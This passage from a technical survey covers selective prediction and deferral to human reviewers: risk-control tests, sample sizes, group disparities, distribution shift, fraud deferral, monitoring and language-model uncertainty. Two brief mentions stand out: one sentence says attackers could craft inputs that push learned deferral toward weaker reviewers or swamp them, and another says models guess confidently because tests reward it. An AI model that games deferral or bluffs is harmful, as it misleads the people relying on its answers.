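The 5% applies to a single threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the clinic instead tries 20 thresholds on the same 1,000 cases and keeps any that passes. If all 20 were slightly too risky and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tests share cases, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

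One solution is to make each test stricter. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeated halving, which takes about log₂ m steps for m cases, and divide the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps. With 1,000 cases there are ten steps, so each is allowed a 0.5% chance of failure instead of 5%. For 6 errors in 600 cases, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.96% to about 2.6%.

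They tested this on collections of photographs, with a permitted failure chance of 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the network classified about 93.5% correctly when it answered everything. With a ceiling of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the test pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the system accepted only 21% with a ceiling of 2%. The selective risk on the test pictures stayed below the ceiling in all 38 combinations of collection, network and ceiling that they tested.

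Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a separate hypothesis that the risk is above the ceiling. For each one, the clinic calculates a p-value, which here is the probability of seeing so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the ceiling. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. Suppose the ceiling is 2% and the clinic tries three thresholds:

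| Confidence at least | Accepted, of 1,000 | Errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 2 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 600 | 6 | 4.4% |
| 85% | 700 | 10 | 17% |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With three thresholds, each p-value must be at most 1.7%, so only the strictest passes. With 20 thresholds, the limit would be 0.25%, and none of these three would pass.

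Fixed-sequence testing loses much less. Before looking at the data, the clinic decides to test the thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, so the 95% and 90% thresholds both pass and the clinic can use 90%. This is valid because to approve any unsafe threshold, the clinic would have to approve the first unsafe one in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the strictest threshold fails, testing stops and the clinic cannot approve any threshold.

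Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover several ceilings at once. The clinic could limit both missed diseases among the patients it clears and needless recalls among those it recalls, with a separate threshold for each decision. For each pair of thresholds, it uses the larger of the two p-values, so a pair passes only if there is good evidence that both ceilings hold.

Conformal risk control, a later method from some of the same researchers, extends the argument behind conformal prediction from coverage to other losses. It needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk can rise, because a stricter threshold removes correct answers as well as wrong ones. But the share of all cases that the model decides wrongly cannot. With n cases, the clinic picks the most lenient threshold for which

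(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ceiling.

With 6 errors among 1,000 cases, the left side is 7/1,001, or 0.7%. The clinic does not need to correct for the number of thresholds, but the guarantee is weaker because it limits only the average error share over many repetitions of the whole procedure. The other methods give 95% confidence in the particular threshold the clinic has chosen.

### How many cases a claim about rare errors needs

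Suppose the clinic wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the model's decisions are wrong. Even if the test turns up no errors at all, the number of accepted cases n must be large enough that such a clean result would be unlikely at the target rate r:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n of about 3/r.

| Target error rate | Accepted cases, no errors | Accepted cases, one error | All cases at 60% acceptance, no errors |
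|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | about 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | about 5,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 50,000 |

These are minimum figures, and a good system can still fail the no-error test. One with a true error rate of half the target passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate still fails about a quarter of the time. The clinic also needs the true answer for every accepted case, which may mean following up thousands of patients whom the model cleared.

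A clinic can sometimes avoid this problem by testing the model on the cases where the serious error is possible. Suppose 0.5% of the people screened have the disease, and the clinic wants the model to miss fewer than 1 disease per 10,000 people screened. The model must then wrongly clear fewer than 2% of diseased patients. The clinic can show this by testing the model on 149 diseased patients, if it clears none of them. Finding that many would take about 30,000 ordinary screenings, but several years of records may already contain them. This method works only if the old cases resemble new ones and the 0.5% figure is right.

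Neither approach proves much about disasters with a shared cause. In the earlier example, a scanner had a 4% chance each year of developing a fault that nobody notices. Thirty thousand scans from one normal year provide no evidence about a faulty year. This risk has to be counted in years of use per scanner, and the clinic would need 74 such years without a fault to show that the yearly chance is below 4%. A claim that a system causes a disaster less than once in 10,000 years therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the system can fail and on safeguards such as checking a random sample of cleared patients, as well as testing.

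### READY: testing the model and the reviewer together

A ceiling on selective risk leaves out what happens to the deferred cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, set a target for the whole system instead. Their method, from the AI data company Scale AI, is for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. It defines reliability as the share of all cases that end with a correct result:

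reliability = acceptance rate × accuracy on accepted cases + review rate × reviewer's accuracy.

The developer first runs the agent on every case, then uses the development cases to find the review policy that meets the reliability target with the least human review. They then freeze that policy and test it on held-out cases. The policy qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability is at or above the target.

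Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 750 clinical audits with 16 agent systems. In each audit, an agent searches a patient's records to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. The policy accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a reviewer. Reviewers see only finished audits, so the experiment does not cover a person stepping in while the agent is working.

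Half the audits were used to choose the threshold and the other half to test it. A threshold could do well on the first half by luck, so it had to exceed the target there by at least 5 percentage points. Across 31 targets and 16 systems, 95% of the chosen policies qualified with this margin and only 46% without it.

With a target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. One of them, Gemini-3.1-Pro, qualified only because its policy sent every case to the reviewer. GLM-5.2, which needed the least review (10.9%), failed because the lower bound on its reliability was 72.5%, even though the estimate was 76.2%.

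The main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the development cases without review. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a reviewer for 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If the developer had picked the cases at random, both systems would have needed review on about 48% of them to meet the development requirement of 81%.

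Results for each type of answer imply that, without review, Sonnet 5 was right about 75% of the time on the test half and GPT-5.4 about 69%, a larger difference than the headline figures suggest. This difference does not explain the gap in review, because the thresholds came from the development half, but it shows how much accuracy can vary between two sets of 375 cases.

#### How far the result depends on the reviewer

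No human reviewed any of these audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of deferred cases right, whichever cases were deferred, and repeated the analysis with other values. The table shows the share of cases needing review at the 76% target.

| Reviewer's assumed accuracy | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% | 27.2 |
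| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% | 20.3 |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 9.6 |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% | 3.7 |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% | 1.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 need almost the same amount of review if the reviewer is perfect. When the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs far more review than Sonnet 5, and nine of the 16 systems have to send everything to the reviewer. Sonnet 5 does better under every assumption, but the size of its advantage depends mostly on the reviewer's accuracy, which nobody measured.

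The assumed 90% reviewer accuracy may be too high, because the deferred cases were probably hard. The published figures imply that each agent was right on only about 55% of the deferred cases in the test half. Chatrath and colleagues also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each frozen policy would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could have clinicians review a sample of deferred audits to check whether their accuracy exceeds the minimum for its policy.

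The reviewer's assumed accuracy of 90% also limits what any policy can achieve, because no agent's accepted answers were that accurate. At a target of 85%, every system needed review for more than 90% of cases. This is largely a result of the set-up, because the 5-point margin raised the accuracy required in development to 90%, which the reviewer alone would only just meet.

#### Costs, confidence steps and simpler rules

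The experiment used no actual prices. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that every review costs the same and that each agent has a fixed cost per case, so the cheapest policy for an agent is the one with the least review. These assumptions are reasonable for choosing a threshold, but they do not show which agent is cheaper overall. If a review costs €20, Sonnet 5 saves about €1.92 per case on review compared with GPT-5.4, but it would lose that advantage if it cost that much more per case to run.

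Two other systems show how the area under the curve can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the development cases, and Qwen had the smaller area (0.219 against 0.255). But at the 76% target, Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for only 33.9%. Qwen's confidence took only 18 different values on the test cases, and the nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, far above the target. When a system states its confidence in round numbers, its users can end up reviewing more cases than they need to.

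A cruder policy, which sent every "indeterminate" answer to the reviewer and applied a confidence threshold to the rest, often did as well or better. Averaged over all targets, it needed review for 48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. At the 76% target, it reduced Sonnet 5's review share to 21.1% and GPT-5.4's to 31.2%, and both still qualified. The agents' "indeterminate" answers were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for "yes" and "no", so the type of answer provided information that the confidence threshold did not use.

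The review share also depends on how success is defined. When Chatrath and colleagues also required that the agent had made no disqualifying mistake in its procedure, the average share rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the share was 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 46.9% for GPT-5.4, a gap about half as large as the original.

#### The optional limit on severe losses

Reliability counts every failure equally. When some failures are much worse than others, READY allows a second requirement, such as a ceiling on CVaR. The developer assigns a loss to each outcome and calculates CVaR on the held-out cases. The developer then resamples those cases many times, recalculates CVaR each time, and takes a high value from the results as an upper bound. The policy qualifies only if this bound is also below the ceiling.

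Chatrath and colleagues describe the method but report no results for it. Their test set of 375 cases would hardly have supported any, because the worst 1% is fewer than four cases. They recommend that a developer with so few cases report insufficient evidence and leave the ceiling unchanged. Even with far more cases, the calculation would cover only the kinds of failure that occurred during the test.

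## Groups and changed conditions that averages hide

An upper bound on selective risk, even one proved on held-out cases, applies to the test cases as a whole. The risk for one group of patients can be much higher than the overall figure, and the proof no longer applies if later patients differ from those in the test.

### When a threshold fails one group

Suppose the clinics test their model on 900 patients from North and 100 from South, first having it decide every case and then having it defer cases where its confidence is below a threshold.

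| Clinic | Patients | Errors, no deferral | Accepted with threshold | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 | 45 (5%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| South | 100 | 30 (30%) | 40 | 16 (40%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) | 840 | 32 (3.8%) |

The threshold halves the overall selective risk but raises it from 30% to 40% in South. The model tends to be more confident there when it is wrong than when it is right, so the threshold defers 46 of its 70 correct answers and only 14 of its 30 errors.

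Deferral may still help South's patients. The model would have been wrong about 14 of the 60 patients it defers, or 23%, so they benefit if the reviewer is wrong about fewer of them. But the model still makes 16 errors among the 40 patients whose cases the clinic treats as safe to automate.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, looked for this pattern in five datasets. In each, a feature usually accompanies the right answer without determining it. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who most need a diagnosis. Jones and colleagues grouped the cases by answer and feature, and tracked accuracy in the worst-performing group as the threshold rose.

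| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | hair colour | gender | falls |
| Waterbirds (photographs) | water bird or land bird | background | rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device (chest X-rays) | fluid around the lung | support device | rises and falls |
| CivilComments (online comments) | toxicity | mention of Christianity | rises and falls |
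| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | how the sentences relate logically | negation words | rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, cutting the acceptance rate to 50% also raised the worst group's accuracy, from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group gained more, going from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues used as a benchmark a hypothetical system with the same total numbers of right and wrong answers, spread across groups without favouring any of them. In the clinics' example, this system would have reduced South's selective risk to 17%. The real systems did substantially worse than the benchmark for the worst group.

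Each group's distribution of margins explains this. A case's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong, where zero confidence means a pure guess. A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on 69% of cases without a threshold and on 82% of the remaining cases with τ = 1. If the mean is −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because most of the remaining cases are confident errors.

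Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric curves of this general kind, accuracy always rises with the threshold if it starts above 50% and always falls if it starts below. Lopsided curves can behave differently. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell. South, which starts at 70%, must have a similar tail.

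Later work found the same problem in predictions of numbers. In an insurance dataset used in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), the minority group's average squared error rose as a standard method accepted fewer cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes such gaps to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups.

Deferral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict pupils' answers to mathematics questions and withhold about 20% of predictions. The models withheld 19–22% of predictions for every gender category, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Even when deferral rates are equal, error rates among the accepted cases can differ, so a clinic needs to measure both for each group.

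### How deferral changes the reviewer's queue

Models can also defer more often on some classes than on others. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer of the two classes made up 3.2% of the training images. The methods deferred about 10% of all images, but between 38% and 48% of those in the rare class. On tweets, removing most examples of one class from the training data raised that class's share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%.

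A clinic may want to send many patients with a rare disease to a doctor, but this changes the mix of cases the doctor sees. Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix can affect accuracy. They asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether they were right. People who saw equal numbers of each kind were right 75% of the time, compared with 65–66% for those whose images were 90% one kind.

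People made the additional errors on the more common type of image. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix. This differs from the usual finding in visual searches, such as airport screening, where people miss the rare target. The participants were not specialists, and a doctor who knows how rare a disease is might respond differently. Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling reviewers what mix to expect, a precaution that takes little effort.

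### Remedies and what they cost

The main remedies differ in when the clinic must know a patient's group.

| Remedy | Group needed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | in testing and use | more deferrals in hard groups |
| Multicalibration | in calibration and use | many labelled cases per group |
| Group-conditional coverage | in calibration and use | larger prediction sets in hard groups |
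| Worst-group training | in training only | usually a higher average error rate |

#### Separate thresholds

The clinics could set a ceiling on each group's selective risk and find a separate threshold for each group. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) formulates this as minimizing the number of undecided cases while keeping every group's error rate under the same ceiling. A model that must decide every case may be unable to meet such ceilings, so the option to defer can make equal treatment easier.

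However, a separate threshold cannot fix a bad ranking. In South, raising the threshold made the accepted cases riskier, so the clinics may find no threshold that meets a ceiling of, say, 4%. They would then have to review all South patients until they had a better model. This would add only 40 reviews per 1,000 patients, but every South patient would have to wait for a reviewer.

Testing each group separately also takes more data. To show with 95% confidence that selective risk is below 2%, the clinics need at least 149 accepted cases without an error. At the acceptance rates in the example, they would need to screen 178 patients to get 149 accepted cases overall, but about 3,700 to get 149 from South.

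Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured when separate thresholds are worth using. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted 13,859 items, such as prices, from 800 receipts, and 49% were correct. The items were divided into three groups by the strength of the evidence that they appeared on the receipt. With an error ceiling of 10% and a 90% confidence requirement, one threshold for all items accepted about 9% of them, and separate thresholds accepted 17%. On an easier set of 1,999 items from forms, separate thresholds did worse, accepting 15% against 28%, because splitting the data left less of it for each group.

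Separate thresholds helped when error rates differed greatly between groups and the confidence score did not reflect the difference. When Gurram used a more flexible score that already accounted for the evidence, separate thresholds did not help. Errors on the same receipt tended to occur together, which roughly halved the effective number of test cases. A clinic could have the same problem if many of its test patients were scanned on the same machine.

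#### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated overall and wrong about every group. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 patients a 1% probability of disease. The true rate is 0.5% among the 900 patients from the North clinic and 5.5% among the 100 from the South clinic, which averages 1%. Missing a disease has a loss of 100, and a review, which never errs, has a loss of 2. Based on the model's prediction, clearing a patient has an expected loss of 1, less than the loss from a review, so the clinics clear all 1,000 patients, at a total expected loss of 1,000.

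Multicalibration requires the stated probabilities to match the observed rates within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. For each group g and stated probability v,

E[Y | patient in g, stated probability v] ≈ v,

where Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm looks for a group and a probability where this fails, shifts those predictions by the average error, and repeats. In the example, it changes the probabilities to 0.5% and 5.5%. The clinics then review the South patients, and the expected loss falls to 450 + 200 = 650.

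Average performance improves here along with South's. An accurate correction of size d, applied to a share s of all cases, lowers the Brier score by s · d². The amount of data limits such corrections. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and many will contain hardly any patients. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which leaves gaps between smaller groups unaddressed.

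#### Group-conditional coverage

Conformal prediction sets have the same weakness as a single threshold. Sets with 90% coverage overall could contain the right answer for 92% of North patients but only 72% of South patients. The clinics can correct this by running the conformal procedure separately for each group, which guarantees at least 90% coverage for both. South's sets will probably grow, so more of its patients will need a reviewer or further tests. Coverage is also less stable in small groups. With 25 calibration patients, it would vary by about 6 percentage points, twice as much as with 99.

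#### Worst-group training

Unlike the other remedies, which leave the model's ranking within a group largely unchanged, worst-group training changes the model itself. It applies the distributionally robust rule to groups by choosing the model with the smallest average loss in its worst group.

Suppose one model has an error rate of 2% in North and 30% in South, and another has 6% and 10%. Worst-group training would select the second. Among 900 patients from North and 100 from South, the second model makes 20 fewer errors in South and 36 more in North. If all errors are equally bad, the clinics need a reason to give South's patients extra weight, such as a duty not to offer anyone a service with such a high error rate.

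Deferral provides another reason to train models this way. When Jones and colleagues did so, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the threshold rose, at close to the rate of their even-handed benchmark, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. If the second model's errors are easier to catch with a threshold, the whole system could make fewer errors even though the model alone makes more.

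### Confident errors after a change

All these remedies need labelled cases from each group, and a clinic has none from a brand-new scanner. The clinic's confidence threshold may not help either. Suppose the model measures the brightness b of a spot on a scan and has learned that the log-odds of disease are b − 5. Brightness ranged from 0 to 10 in the training data. For a patient with a brightness of 5, the model estimates a 50% chance of disease, so the clinic defers the case to a human.

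Suppose a new scanner makes every spot 5 units darker. The same patient now measures 0, the model's stated probability is 0.7%, and the clinic clears the patient with over 99% confidence. With its usual band of 2–60%, the clinic would clear anyone whose true risk was below about 75%. The new scanner has moved the hard cases away from the boundary between sick and healthy, where the model is least confident.

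In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of the accuracy and calibration of uncertainty methods on changed data. More recently, Wundram and Baumgartner compared learned deferral with uncertainty methods on familiar and unfamiliar eye images, and concluded that the uncertainty methods may be a promising choice. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) writes that attackers could exploit learned deferral by altering inputs to send cases to weaker decision-makers or overload the reviewers.

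#### Novelty detectors

Novelty rejection needs a detector that compares each new case with the training data, and a cut-off for how different a case may be. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) recommends tuning this cut-off, because a model can still beat a person on cases that are only slightly unfamiliar. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) builds the comparison into the confidence score by also accounting for the case's distance from the training data and for similar training cases that the model got right.

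The detector would miss many patients in the scanner example. A brightness of 0 or 2 was common in the training data, so such a scan doesn't look new. The clinic can see the change only by comparing a whole day's scans with earlier ones.

#### Reweighted conformal methods

If the mix of patients changes but the relationship between scans and diagnoses stays the same, a clinic can reweight its old calibration cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration patients were over 70, but half of the new patients are. Each older patient's score should get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each younger patient's score a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The clinic uses these weights when it calculates the cut-off for its prediction sets.

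Reweighting reduces the effective number of cases, here from 1,000 to 360. This number is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each case's weight. The clinic also has to estimate the weights, which is difficult for images or records with many variables. If the calibration data contain no patients over 70, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. It also cannot correct for the new scanner, because the same brightness now implies a different risk.

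### Switching policies in fraud detection

Learned deferral relies on estimates of how well the model and each reviewer will do, and a change in conditions can make all of these estimates wrong. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* that a system should switch policies when its uncertainty indicates an unfamiliar situation. A master's thesis of the same title (Pearson, 2024) describes two such methods and tests them on fraud.

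The first method multiplies the model's log-odds z by a density score d, which is near 1 for familiar cases and near 0 for unfamiliar ones. With z = −5, the predicted probability of fraud is 0.7% when d = 1, 27% when d = 0.2 and 50% when d = 0. The method also moves its estimate of each reviewer's accuracy towards that reviewer's past average.

The second method switches completely between two policies. For each case, it builds a prediction set from the density of the training data, including "fraud" only if the case resembles past frauds and "legitimate" only if it resembles past legitimate cases. If the case resembles neither, the set is empty and the system sends the case directly to a human. Otherwise, the system uses learned deferral to choose between the model and the reviewers.

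Reviewers have limited time, so both methods assign cases in batches. Each case goes to one decision-maker, and each reviewer gets a fixed number of cases. Within these limits, a solver looks for the assignment with the highest total estimated chance of correct decisions. In the second method, the solver also sets the cut-off for unfamiliar cases in each batch.

#### The test and its costs

The data were a million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and about 1% were fraudulent. A separate alert model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, of which 12% were fraudulent. The deferral systems handled only these flagged applications. The alert model caught about 51% of frauds in this period, so almost half never reached the systems being compared.

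A missed fraud was given a cost of 1 and a false alarm a cost of 0.056. This ratio comes from a common industry limit of 5% on false alarms, not from measured losses. The limit led to an alert threshold of 5.26%, and 0.0526/0.9474 = 0.056. Elsewhere, Pearson describes false alarms as much more costly than missed fraud at Feedzai, the fraud-detection company that supported the work. A bank with those costs could get quite different results.

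Pearson added random noise to 20% of the test cases to imitate a changed environment. The reviewers were simulated, and their average costs were close to the model's. The experiments covered 500 combinations of noise, team size, deferral rate (10% to 50%), and amount of data on past reviews. The table gives the cost per 100 cases with five reviewers and 40% of cases deferred.

| Noise | Policy switching | Density scaling | Learned deferral | Novelty rejection alone | Random deferral |
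|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical fields only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Under high noise, policy switching cost 18% less than learned deferral. With noise only in the numerical fields, the difference was far smaller than the margin of error. Across the wider experiments, learned deferral did better than novelty rejection about 94% of the time when noise was milder and reviewers could take at least 40% of cases. Novelty rejection did better about 78% of the time under medium and high noise. Neither was better throughout, which supports switching between them.

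Policy switching did better under high noise than under low noise, probably because heavily altered cases are easier to recognise. Real criminals try to make their applications look ordinary, which is the opposite of adding random noise. A fraud that resembles past legitimate cases would not produce an empty set, so the system would not switch. The test also gave reviewers twice the capacity needed for the altered cases. If they could take only 10% of cases, at least half of the altered ones would go to the model under any policy.

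### Monitoring a system in use

Some warning signs appear before the true answers are known. For each group and scanner, a clinic can track the average of each important measurement, the distribution of stated probabilities, the deferral rate and the length of the reviewers' queue. In the scanner example, average brightness would fall by 5 units on the first day. For the density-based sets, Pearson suggests also tracking how often the set is empty. If the cut-off was set to produce empty sets for 2% of familiar cases, but 20% of a new batch have them, the data have probably changed.

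These signals show that something has changed, but not whether the model is making more errors. The deferral rate could change just because the mix of patients is different. The meaning of a measurement can also change while its average stays the same, as when criminals copy the profile of good customers.

The clinic needs true answers to detect errors, but it rarely gets them for the cases the model accepts. A patient the model clears goes home without the second opinion a deferred patient gets, and a missed disease may take a year to appear. A bank that rejects an application never learns whether the customer would have been honest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that learned deferral needs true answers that do not depend on the reviewers' own decisions, and that these are often unavailable. Retraining only on deferred cases would leave out the confident errors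 that the clinic most needs to find.

The clinic should therefore audit some accepted cases at random, because auditing only the least confident ones would again miss the confident errors. Suppose it checks 50 accepted cases a week and investigates if it finds three or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, this causes a false alarm in 1.4% of weeks. If the rate rises to 10%, each weekly audit has an 89% chance of detecting the change.

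A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. In the first example of this section, 40 random audits would include about two patients from South. If the clinics check 20 patients from each site, they should find, on average, about eight errors in South and 0.4 in North. To estimate the total, they count each South error 40/20 = 2 times and each North error 800/20 = 40 times. This gives an average estimate of 8 × 2 + 0.4 × 40 = 32, the true number of errors.

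In Gurram's audit, three people checked 149 accepted items without seeing one another's answers or the system's, and found two errors. The estimated error rate was 1.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 4.8%. This modest sample was enough to show that the rate was well below the 10% ceiling, but would not have been enough to show that it was below 1%. The audit also found that 21% of the receipt items that the automatic check had marked as errors were correct.

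Some audited patients need a different test or later follow-up, because a second person looking at the same darkened scan may miss the same disease. The clinic also needs spare reviewers in case an audit finds a problem, because the safest response may be to defer every case from the affected scanner until someone finds the cause.

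## Language models and agents that must know when to ask

The screening model chooses between two answers and outputs a probability for each. A language model writes its answer in words, and often no single number gives the probability that it is right. An agent built on a language model may also take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result. Its designers have to find a usable signal of uncertainty and decide when that signal should stop the agent.

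### Four signals of doubt

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these probabilities and three other signals of uncertainty.

| Signal | How to get it | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | read the probability of the answer given | the model's probabilities | almost none |
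| Stated confidence | ask the model for a percentage | text only | about one line of text |
| Agreement | ask several times and count matching answers | text only | one full answer per repeat |
| Probe | train a small classifier to predict errors from the network's internal activity | the network's internals | little, once trained |

Token probabilities work best when the answer comes from a fixed list. The GLiDE models of Allahyar and colleagues give each option a short code and compare only the probabilities of those codes. On a leaderboard with hidden test questions, their calibration error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1 to 8.0 for five competing models. Free text is harder because the probability of one answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so each wording can look unlikely even when the meaning is hardly in doubt.

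Developers can avoid this by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups. The entropy is 0.72 bits if eight of ten answers mean Paris and two mean Lyon, and zero if all ten mean Paris. But this method cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. In Saketos and colleagues' work on medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were often wrong.

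Stated confidence is available from any model, and it was good enough to reduce the number of reviews in the READY audits. But Lin and colleagues report that it tends towards high, round numbers. It also depends on how the user words the request, and training on human preferences can worsen overconfidence.

Probes can detect uncertainty that a model's output doesn't express. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length internally represent whether a problem has a solution, yet often fail to abstain when it has none. But customers of a closed model can't use probes, because they can't access the model's internals. Among the 120 papers they collected, Lin and colleagues also found none that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict errors in an agent's actions.

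### Agreement as a deferral signal in epilepsy care

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, tested a form of agreement on the records of children with epilepsy in Uganda. A language model had to predict from the clinic notes which of ten drugs, alone or in combination, the doctor had prescribed. With ordinary prompts, its errors reflected Western prescribing habits. Repeating the question would probably not have revealed these errors, because the same habits would have affected every answer.

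Their system, MANANA, compares its predictions for 50 patients with the real prescriptions and revises its instructions over 15 rounds. It keeps the five versions of the instructions that did best on 20 other patients. Each version then proposes three drug regimens in order of preference, and the confidence in regimen y is

confidence(y) = Σ wₖ · πⱼ, summing over the versions k that list y in position j,

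where wₖ is the weight of version k, and π is 0.85 for first place, 0.11 for second and 0.04 for third. If the five versions have equal weights, and four put a regimen first while the other puts it second, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or 70%.

The table shows how often the top prediction matched the doctor's prescription in two groups of patients. MANANA learned only from group A.

| Cases the system keeps | Group A | Group B |
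|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

These figures imply that only about 50% of predictions in the less confident half matched in group A, and 55% in group B. The signal therefore separated easy cases from hard ones well, even in a group the system had not learned from.

A match with the doctor does not show that the drug worked. Doctors may have prescribed one drug because another was out of stock or too expensive, and the system would learn those choices too. The overall figures also mix easy and hard prescriptions. When any of the three proposals could count as a match, MANANA matched 90–97% of single-drug regimens in group A, depending on the visit, but only 31–73% of combinations. A clinic would need to know whether the confident half is equally reliable for single drugs and combinations.

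Rajesh and colleagues used the test cases themselves to illustrate possible cut-offs, but a clinic would have to fix one beforehand. They write that the system could "auto-handle" the half of cases in which it is most confident, but they also say in their responsible-use statement that a clinician should oversee every recommendation. With that oversight, the system would assist the clinician, and its confidence score would show which patients also need a specialist.

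### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns from a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can learn one only if the text mentions it, and one mention is often not enough. Their theorem implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the collection appear exactly once, the model will invent an answer for at least about 20% of birthdays.

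Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 100 questions where a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns about 30 points and abstaining earns none. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine scored answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for "I don't know". Training on human ratings adds to the problem, because raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out.

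Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

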